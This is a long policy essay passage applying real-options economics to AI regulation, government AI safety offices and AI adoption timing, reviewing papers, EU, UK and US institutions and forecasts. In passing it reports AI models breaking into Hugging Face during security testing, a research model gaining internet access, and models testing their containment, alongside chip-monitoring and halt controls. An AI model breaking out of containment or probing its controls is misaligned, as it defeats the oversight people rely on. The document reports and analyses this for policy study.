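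The housing data at least show that builders use the suspension option. In Bar-Ilan and Strange's model a firm gains nothing by stopping early, so the exit option can't explain why unsold houses stood unfinished. The evidence that mining firms use the exit option is mostly anecdotal. Marmer and Slade mention seven Chilean copper projects due to open in 2013 that were postponed when prices fell, but postponing an unfinished mine could equally count as suspension. Marmer and Slade couldn't use closing dates, because many were missing and a mine may close because it runs out of ore.

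Shipping offers another way to measure what an investor expects to gain. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, modelled owners who can order new ships and retire old ones. Second-hand prices directly reflect what buyers think a working ship is worth, including the right to retire it later. An earlier version, *Time to Build and Shipping Prices* (Kalouptsidi, 2011), explained that researchers can therefore estimate a ship's value from sales. Marmer and Slade, by contrast, deduced the value of mines from their owners' decisions.

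The lag depends on how busy shipyards are. According to *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market*, a new ship takes 18 months or more to arrive. Kalouptsidi calculated that prices would be lower if the lag stopped lengthening during booms, and lower still if ships arrived at once. The calculation covers the lag's effect on the whole market, not how the lag changes an owner's response to uncertainty. The model also doesn't include pausing construction.

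To separate the option to suspend construction from the option to exit, a researcher would need to follow projects from the decision to start until they closed, recording any pauses and how much the owner could still avoid paying at each stage. If suspension matters more, volatility should lengthen construction, especially where most of the bills come late. If exit matters more, construction should continue on schedule and more projects should close soon after they are finished.

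### From commercial projects to public institutions

For commercial projects, the evidence supports starting from a positive waiting premium and lowering it only for a specific reason, such as a contract that lets the builder stop cheaply. The American copper mines are too unusual to justify assuming that a long lag makes uncertainty harmless. No study here estimates how much the premium falls with each extra year of construction, so that number still has to come from a model. A firm may also wait because its managers are cautious or it can't borrow, so data showing that firms wait don't establish that waiting was the best choice.

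Like these projects, public institutions spend money they can't fully recover, take time to become useful and may receive important news before they are ready. The Indian data include public projects, and larger projects took longer under both public and private ownership. On average, a project twice the size took about 13 percent longer.

The methods that reveal a mining firm's threshold don't work for a public body that sells nothing. It has no product price to compare with its starting date, and no resale market shows what the finished institution is worth. Its starting date may depend on a budget or an election, so a late start doesn't show that officials were waiting for better information. When it delays, the public goes without the benefit, and that loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

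Research on government policy does not fill this gap. *Providing Certainty* (2026) cites a growing body of work, including two papers from 2025, in which firms invest more when they are surer about taxes, trade rules or environmental policy. In that research, the government creates or removes uncertainty, and private firms decide whether to wait. The paper's model includes a government that is unsure how much vaccine it will need and must decide what to promise manufacturers in advance. The model addresses how a public body can influence when others invest, but not when it should start building its own projects.

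## Deciding what is being delayed: AI rules, safety capacity or AI itself

Writers on AI policy who appeal to the value of waiting disagree partly about what to delay. Some want governments to hold off on new rules, and others want companies to hold off on new AI. While a government waits to regulate, companies keep developing AI. Delaying the use of AI usually requires regulation now, because companies that profit from AI have little reason to slow down on their own. Governments can decide separately when to build safety capacity, which is the staff, expertise, tests, legal powers and organizations needed to reduce risks from advanced AI. They can start building most of it without restricting anyone.

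| Decision | Step that is hard to reverse | Lag | What waiting may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to pass AI rules | Passing a law that is difficult to amend | From noticing a harm to enforcing a rule | Which harms occur and which rules would help |
| When to build safety capacity | Spending money, or losing years by starting late | From first funding to a working institution | Whether serious AI risks are close |
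| When to develop or adopt AI | Becoming dependent on AI, or releasing a dangerous system | From first use to discovering harm, or the time safety research takes | Whether AI is harmful |

### Waiting to write rules

Law usually changes more slowly than technology. Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, sees this gap as a reason to hold back on regulating AI, though many people see it as a reason to regulate quickly. A regulator that can act now or later holds a real option, so a new rule's benefits must also make up for the flexibility lost by adopting it. Waiting lets the regulator see where problems arise before choosing a remedy.

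Mistakes in AI rules can appear quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another bill to change the threshold. The US Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, so a similar mistake in federal law could last for years.

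The case for waiting also depends on what goes wrong in the meantime. Rinehart thinks existing law can deal with many problems, and cites consumer protection, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. A Cato Institute paper likewise advises state and local governments to review their existing powers first and use pilot programs to find the gaps. But the number of documents doesn't show how much of the risk they cover. Winter and Bullock point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing it to the public without warning could have caused serious harm, and they think doing so would probably have been legal.

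Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, treat regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. A government therefore needs less certainty before adopting a rule that is easy to repeal. Gibson and Tang also conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the harm from AI could be close to existential. As with climate change, the harm done while waiting may be harder to undo than the rule, which is a reason to regulate rather than wait.

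A law that prevents regulation can be a commitment too. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the measure because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it or to pass rules of its own. They thought Congress should wait to block state laws until it knew which ones were causing problems.

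### Building capacity before rules

Like Rinehart, Winter and Bullock dislike premature rules, but they want governments to start preparing now. They assume that AI could transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. They expect AI's military uses to force governments to get involved eventually. They also assume a building lag of years, because governments must hire scarce experts, set up secure testing and design suitable legal powers, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond well.

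They want governments to collect safety information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard against theft and hire more experts than they currently need. They would spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on these measures. Even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, they argue, the other 5 percent would justify the cost a thousand times over.

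This argument shows at most that building capacity is better than never building it, not that building this year is better than building next year. The lag doesn't settle the timing either, because it doesn't change the waiting premium for a builder who has to finish.

But a government can shrink an expert office if AI progress stalls. Much of the office's cost is salaries, which the government pays as the work goes on, so it would lose only what it had already spent. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant in that case. The government therefore has something like a suspension option, which weakens the case for waiting, though experts who leave take their knowledge with them and may be hard to replace.

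### Applying Rinehart's argument to capacity

Rinehart argues that regulators should hold their authority in reserve until they have better information, but doesn't discuss a building lag. The argument assumes that regulators could then use their authority well at short notice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a decision made in stages isn't always a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly and a meaningful decision still to make. A legislature may be free to pass a law next year, but that freedom is worth less if nobody in government can design or enforce the law. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss this problem in Europe, where a precautionary approach risks producing rules without the expertise to enforce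 them.

A government also learns less from waiting if it lacks safety capacity. Customers and courts may discover that an AI product discriminates or misleads people, but discovering a dangerous ability before a model's release takes skilled testers with access to the model. Companies that adopt AI also learn less if they only wait. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company has to run a small paid trial to learn about its own needs, and it can still decline to go further. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", which is a reason to build the capacity to detect them.

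Private organizations could do some of the testing. But Winter and Bullock note that the two leading proposals for private AI regulators, one by Dean Ball and one by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, rely on a competent government office to license and supervise the regulators.

Rinehart's argument does apply to specialized capacity. A government might build an office around one way of identifying dangerous models, such as the computing power used to train them, and then find that small models had become just as dangerous, so it has more to gain by waiting to build something so specific. General skills in testing models and handling sensitive information are a safer early investment, because they will be useful under many different rules.

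### The cost to innovation

Winter and Bullock say their measures would have only a negligible effect on innovation. If that is wrong, building early also means losing some innovation in the meantime. Their best example is a reporting rule proposed under President Biden. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. That estimate covers sending the reports but not preparing them, although the companies were already doing some of the safety work the reports would have described. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea.

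Some of the other measures are more demanding. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits are a heavier burden than reports, that publishing information can expose trade secrets, and that whistleblower protections may lead to some frivolous lawsuits. They believe good design would keep these problems small, but they don't estimate how large they would be.

Companies' expectations about what the government will do next might do more harm. Rinehart observes that when a regulator keeps the option to wait, companies face regulatory uncertainty. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. The study suggests that companies respond to rules that may never apply to them, but the 35 percent figure can't be used to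 estimate the effect of an expert AI office, which would not make companies liable for anything.

The flexible rules that Winter and Bullock favor could add to this uncertainty for companies. They want agencies to define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. But they also think the fixed $100 million threshold in SB 1047 was probably meant to reassure startups.

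Capacity might also reduce uncertainty, because a government that understands AI has less reason to pass sweeping rules in a panic. Bullock (2026) suggests in the newsletter AI Frontiers that companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently if public demand for regulation surges. The claim of negligible cost is convincing for hiring, government testing and short confidential reports, but much less certain for audits and broad new powers.

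### The worry that governments will act too soon

A government that can regulate may be more inclined to do so. Bullock compares this libertarian worry to giving the government a hammer and hoping that agencies won't start "hallucinating nails". The worry is a serious problem for the option argument, which assumes that whoever holds an option will use it at the right time. If capacity makes bad rules more likely, that risk also counts against building it.

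In their essay, Winter and Bullock rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, though Bullock doesn't promise that agencies will never abuse new powers. They point out that most of their proposals provide information and expertise, not the power to stop companies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers, which a government could use to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They believe the US Department of War had already misused existing powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. If they are right, a government can abuse its authority without an expert AI office, and keeping it uninformed offers little protection.

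This reply is persuasive for a team of model testers but less so for an agency that can rewrite its own definitions. A cautious government could hire testers and start testing now, but wait to grant the broader powers until the need for them is clearer.

### Slowing AI itself

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If a disaster then reveals widespread harm, some sectors that switched cannot go back. Every year without a disaster makes harm seem less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

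In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is still to come falls to about 8 percent. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the new technology improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage if it proves harmful. Faster improvement also makes the distant benefits so large that a short delay matters less.

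These delays are long partly because the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so society gives up very little by waiting at first. With the slower rate of improvement, Acemoglu and Lensman's equations imply that no sector should switch for about 18 years. The case for adopting early would be stronger if the technology were already much more useful.

They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans instead assumes that wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose AI provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but does damage of 4 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. With no chance to learn, society should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If using AI everywhere would reveal any harm, and society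 could then withdraw it, the limit rises to 39 percent. (Gans's draft has a sign error that would make it 61 percent.) So it can be worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

If society can't withdraw AI, the same model gives a more cautious answer. Society should adopt AI everywhere at once only if the probability of harm is below 15 percent. Between 15 and about 28 percent, it should start with part of the economy, and above that it should not start.

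The best speed therefore depends on whether people can discover a harm without widespread use and whether they can reverse course afterward. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with AI in schools or on social media. Learning about harms through use makes sense only if society can survive the first one it discovers.

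Gans also recommends investing early in ways to limit harm, including the capacity to regulate quickly, and describes this as a form of insurance. Such investments make adopting AI more worthwhile, so good safety capacity can be a reason to move faster. Building that capacity is therefore a different policy from slowing AI.

Slowing the development of AI helps only if someone uses the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

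In Gan's main scenario, the final model without safety research would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's ceiling allows. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, reaching the ceiling would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up either the ceiling or the 30-month deadline.

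One policy in the model starts with safety research alone and then continues it alongside development. At the lowest productivity that lets this policy satisfy both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

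### A race that removes the value of waiting

Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, instead models two countries racing to deploy AI that can do anything a human mind can do. Deployment is the irreversible step, and the relevant lag is the time needed for safety research. The winner takes the whole prize, V, while a catastrophe costs each country D. If deployment costs I and the AI is safe with probability π, the expected payoffs are

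leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

A country faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between them. It deploys as soon as V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe would cost each country 20, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The race leads to deployment once the prize is worth 1.25. The leader's expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches 6.25, and a planner who counted both countries' losses would wait for 11.25. Doubling the cost of catastrophe raises the leader's break-even prize to 11.25 and the planner's threshold to 21.25, but the race threshold stays at 1.25. With the original catastrophe cost, the race threshold falls to zero if each country believes its own AI is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's.

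Tan's conclusion that waiting has effectively zero value comes largely from the assumptions. Tan assumes that when one country holds back, its rival deploys at that same moment, with the same risk. If restraint by one country led the other to wait as well, both would have more time for safety research and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan compares the payoffs at a single moment and does not price the option to wait, leaving that for future work. The model is better read as a warning about what happens when neither country expects restraint from the other.

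Changing the payoffs could slow the race. In the example above, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the prize would raise the deployment threshold to the planner's 11.25. Each country could also have to put up a deposit that it would lose if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the ideal deposit is twice what the catastrophe would cost each country. No country could pay that much, but a smaller deposit would still help.

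In this model, a warning, meaning an event or finding that makes a serious AI risk clear enough to prompt action, would help only if it led both countries to adopt measures such as safety certificates or a shared prize. It might convince them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that alone would not be enough because the harm cancels out. Certificates require people who can test AI systems, so even here the response to a warning depends on safety capacity.

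### The worry that capacity is too little

An expert office may be of little use if it has nothing left to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, which a government can find and monitor, but running the finished model may take only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, it is very hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy, and Barnett classes both its creation and its release as almost impossible to reverse.

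Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett wants governments to act before they have clear evidence. Some of the recommendations are close to Winter and Bullock's, including mandatory reporting, whistleblower protections and possible audits. Others go further and would have governments track AI chips, limit direct sales to small buyers, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and develop ways to monitor what chips are doing. Barnett says the costs today would be relatively small. They would still be more than trivial for chip makers and small buyers.

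Bullock replies to people who want stricter rules that building capacity is still better than the status quo, even if it doesn't go far enough. Winter and Bullock add that their measures have a realistic chance of becoming law soon, while a treaty banning advanced AI does not. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make the world safer if authoritarian states continued the research. To address that problem, Barnett proposes international verification, which would itself need inspectors and monitoring technology.

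These replies give supporters of stricter rules a good reason to back capacity as well. But they don't show that capacity alone will be enough, because that depends on how quickly it arrives. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the lower rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need about 40 in five years. At the higher rate, it would need three chips in two years. An office that took longer than that to build could not control such models by watching large data centers.

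## Estimating how long AI safety capacity takes to build

Winter and Bullock assume that safety capacity takes years to build. The experience of three governments that have built some suggests that the lag depends on what the capacity is for. Britain and the United States each took about a year from announcing an office to testing a leading AI model with its developer's consent. The European Union took more than five years from proposing a law to being able to make a developer change or withdraw a model.

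### Dating each stage

An office that deals with AI risks needs a mandate, a budget, staff and access to AI models before it can run a useful test. To overrule companies, it also needs enforceable powers. Estimating its building lag means deciding what the office must be able to do, then finding the date when it had everything that job requires. Adding up the length of every stage would overstate the lag, because an office can hire testers while it negotiates access.

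| Stage | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | April 2023 as a taskforce, November 2023 as an institute | November 2023, revised in June 2025 | January 2024 |
| Budget and staff | £100 million at the start; now more than 100 technical staff | About $15 million a year | 145 staff in July 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, from August 2024 | Power to demand access from August 2026 |
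| First useful test | Results published in May 2024 | November 2024, jointly with the UK | September 2026, by the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Enforceable powers | None | None | August 2026 |

The lag before the first useful test was 13 months in Britain and 12 in the United States. The UK AI Security Institute saved time by recruiting people who already knew the field. Its chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute was also helped by its funding, which Bullock puts at ten times that of its American counterpart.

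A new office elsewhere might well take longer. Britain and the United States both acted at a time of unusual political interest in AI, and the table leaves out any office that a government planned and then dropped, just as Marmer and Slade's sample left out abandoned mines. But a later office could copy tests that the first ones had to invent.

Running a first test is also a low bar for safety capacity. The British institute didn't publish its first Frontier AI Trends Report, an overview of how leading models' abilities are changing, until December 2025, 32 months after the taskforce began. In November 2026, three years after the American center began, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was still asking for public comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help AI gives someone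 trying to do a task, such as making a weapon.

### When an office can do its job

The EU AI Office existed for about 30 months before the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models could be enforced. The European Commission created the office by a decision of January 24, 2024, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

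The office used those months to work with companies on a voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed before anyone could fine them. Meta did not sign, and X accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A law can therefore change what some companies do before it is enforceable, though those that most need supervision may be the ones that refuse.

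The EU AI Office's new powers take time to use. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model if the documents are not enough, and then require the company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue. The office began with the documents. By September 1 the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright, as a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). When the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year, even though its staff had long experience of competition law.

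The AI Office is also short of people. Soares reports that 38 of its 145 staff worked in the AI safety team in July 2026 and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Estimates of how many people enforce the rules range from about 35 to just over 70, depending on whether they count one team or both. An advisory panel of 60 independent experts had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

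Even an established agency can wait months for access to a model. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. By June it had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described continuing talks about how the European side would keep the model secure. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on July 1 that ENISA still had no access, following a US export ban. ENISA had access five months after the announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

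ENISA got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on September 3. By then the Commission could legally demand access, but OpenAI may have been more willing than Anthropic or faced fewer obstacles. Two cases are too few to show how much the new power helped.

The American center has the opposite combination of strengths. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards so that it can test what the models can really do. But it depends on voluntary agreements, and neither it nor the British institute can order a company to do anything. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles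 to come first.

An office can also lose capacity after building it. The American center has had three names in three years: the AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. With these changes, it had to renegotiate its earlier agreements with companies to match new government priorities. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on leading models. If the center can't publish its test results, they may still be useful inside government, but outsiders can't check its work or act on it.

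The center's budget also limits it. IFP, a think tank, considers $15 million too little for the work the government has given the center. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its rules apply in phases, and a 2026 amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed some of them.

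| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date | Months after entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | Unchanged | 6 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 12 |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged | 24 |
| Duties for high-risk AI systems | August 2026 | December 2027 | 40 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 48 |

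High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Commission wanted to delay the duties for these systems because the technical standards, and the arrangements for checking compliance with them, might not be ready in time. A shortage of capacity can therefore delay a law, and an office can also be left powerless because there is no law to give it powers. The postponement shows that a start date written into law can slip by 12 to 16 months, though it did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risks.

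Amending a law can be much quicker than passing one. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, and the changes were in place by the end of July 2026, about eight months later. But this amendment gave companies more time to comply, and one that imposed new duties would probably meet more opposition.

National governments add another delay. By March 2026, only eight of the EU's 27 members had told the Commission about the enforcement contact points they should have set up by August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai. National authorities will enforce many of the high-risk rules, so even the new dates may be too early for some countries.

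### How long people take to hire and train

Recruitment alone can take more than a year. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that by August 2026 the Commission was advertising posts in the AI Office's two enforcement units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. That is a wait of five to 17 months, and the extra posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

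Forty more people would bring the two units to about 110. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. If the units kept adding 40 people a year, they would reach that number in early 2029.

There is much less evidence on training. MATS, a program for new AI safety researchers, lasts about three months, and some participants stay for another six to twelve. Most already have technical training, so turning a capable scientist or programmer into a junior researcher takes roughly three to fifteen months. Training someone to lead a testing team takes longer. If training starts only after hiring, adding this range to the Commission's recruitment times gives a total of between eight months and almost three years for a newly trained evaluator. An office can avoid most of the training by recruiting experts,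 as Britain did, but experts are scarce, and another office or company may lose them.

The shortage does not seem to come from a lack of interest. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) received 9.5 times as many applications for its seasonal research fellowship in 2025 as in 2024, while its staff grew from 20 to 28 (LawAI, 2026). These are mostly legal and policy researchers, not people who test models, but having few experienced supervisors limits how fast a field can grow, even when it has many applicants.

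### How quickly a company can respond

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. By August it had announced a two-week pause in some training of models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was on hold, TechSpot reported. Under a new rule, staff halt the process that caused a security alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

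In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training had no live internet access and its strongest models were continually testing the containment. A central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

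OpenAI could do all this in days or weeks because it already owned the computers, employed the engineers and had authority over its own work. Its speed is therefore a poor guide to how long a government would need to build an office. Acting quickly also didn't solve the problem, since the incident that led to the second pause came only a month after the company announced the first.

A government with the right people and powers could also act quickly, but it has to hear about a problem first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants the law to require companies to report incidents, and wants governments to prepare their response before the next one.

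### How much time is available

OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026). Independent forecasts differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, by which he meant a burst of progress that produces AI better than any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

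Suppose a government with no AI office decides to build one in January 2027. At the British and American pace, it would run its first useful test in early 2028, just before OpenAI's target date. At the pace of the EU AI Office, it would have enforceable powers in mid-2029. That assumes legislators had already agreed on most of the law, as they had in Europe when the Commission created the office. If they had to start with a first proposal, the office would get those powers in about spring 2032.

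If Patel's forecast is right, the powers would come a few months before AI matched the best human experts, or a couple of years after. If Erdil's median estimate is right, even the slower government would have years to spare. An existing office only needs to expand, but the Commission's recruitment times suggest that even this could take most of 2027.

Past forecasts give some reason to plan for the shorter timelines. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most people, including experts, had expected too little progress. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so OpenAI might miss its target by a little. But a government can't use these dates to determine when AI will become dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in happened well before any of them, and a very capable AI might do no serious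 harm for years.

### Whether AI will shorten the lag

If AI can do research, it might also do much of the work of a safety office, so a government that waited could build one faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) offers some support. In October, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

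OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent when writing the code that makes models available to users. Monitoring is closer to what a safety office does, so AI may soon be able to help with that work. But OpenAI's agents work inside the company's own systems, while a government office often has to negotiate for much more limited access.

LawAI's researchers expect AI to take over many of the tasks of complying with AI rules, including summarizing training data, running standard safety tests and searching for ways to make another model misbehave. The same tools could help an office run its tests and read what companies send it, and could reduce the number of junior evaluators it has to train. But LawAI expects people to remain important in some kinds of testing, and technology cannot shorten a waiting period set by law.

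AI help may also be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the American center's whole $15 million budget would pay for 25 researchers' AI use but not their salaries.

The stages that took longest in Europe had little to do with research. The AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's powers, so faster research could not have brought it forward. Better AI would not have lifted the export ban that preceded ENISA's wait for Mythos, or made Anthropic and the EU trust each other's security. Legislators still have to approve a mandate and a budget. In Britain and the United States, AI that halved the whole period before the first test would have saved only about six months, and much of that period was spent on hiring and negotiation.

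How much an office can rely on AI for testing also depends on whether it can trust the AI. If the AI comes from the company being examined, or has similar faults to the model it is testing, the office needs people who can check the AI's conclusions, and those people are the hardest to hire.

AI companies benefit from the same tools and already use them heavily. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that in September OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every day its human staff worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the chief scientist was at the same time calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If AI cuts three months from the time a government needs to build safety capacity but brings dangerous models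 forward by six, the government has three months less to spare.

LawAI's researchers suggest that a legislature could pass a safety law now that takes effect only when AI has made it cheap to follow. The legislature would then finish its work years before the rule was needed. Their example is a law to control exports of models with dangerous abilities. It would start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an AI system could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1 percent, for at most $10,000 a model. As the researchers acknowledge, nothing in their sample text would force the secretary to make that finding. The government would also still need people able to measure the error rates.

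## Calculating whether to start building before a warning

A government that knows how long safety capacity takes to build must still decide whether to start now or wait for a warning. It can't simply copy the investment thresholds for mines, factories and ships.

### Where the price-based models stop working

McDonald and Siegel assumed that the investor knows today's V, the value of the finished project. A firm could learn V by building the project and selling the right to its income. A government can't sell the benefits of a canal, so for public projects McDonald and Siegel let V stand for the analysts' best guess of the gain in social welfare. For safety capacity, even today's V is uncertain, because it depends on whether advanced AI is dangerous and how much a new office could do about it. There are also no past prices from which to estimate σ or δ.

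The main uncertainty is also about an unknown fact, not a fluctuating price, so a single warning could make a doubtful project urgent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on a similar problem in climate economics. In it, waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon.

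Harm may also come before the capacity is ready. In one version of McDonald and Siegel's model, the opportunity can vanish because V suddenly drops to zero, and a yearly risk of this has the same effect as adding that risk to the discount rate. For the earlier $6 million project, a risk of 5 percent a year lowers the waiting premium from 43 to 35 percent if V otherwise behaves as before. But their investor gets a finished project on the day of payment, so investing sooner always lowers the risk of missing out. When a project takes years to build, an early start achieves nothing if the harm comes during construction.

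### A model with a warning

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are round numbers, not estimates. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real, a warning arrives at a yearly rate w, after 1/w years on average, and harm follows the warning at a yearly rate h. If it isn't, there is no warning and no harm. Capacity costs C, takes L years to build and prevents a loss of D if it is ready before the harm. The model ignores discounting, which would favor waiting somewhat because the cost comes before the benefit.

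If the danger is real, a government that waits for the warning will be too late if harm follows within L years, which has a probability of 1 − e^(−hL). A government that starts now will be too late only if the warning and the harm both come within L years. Starting now therefore reduces the chance of being too late by

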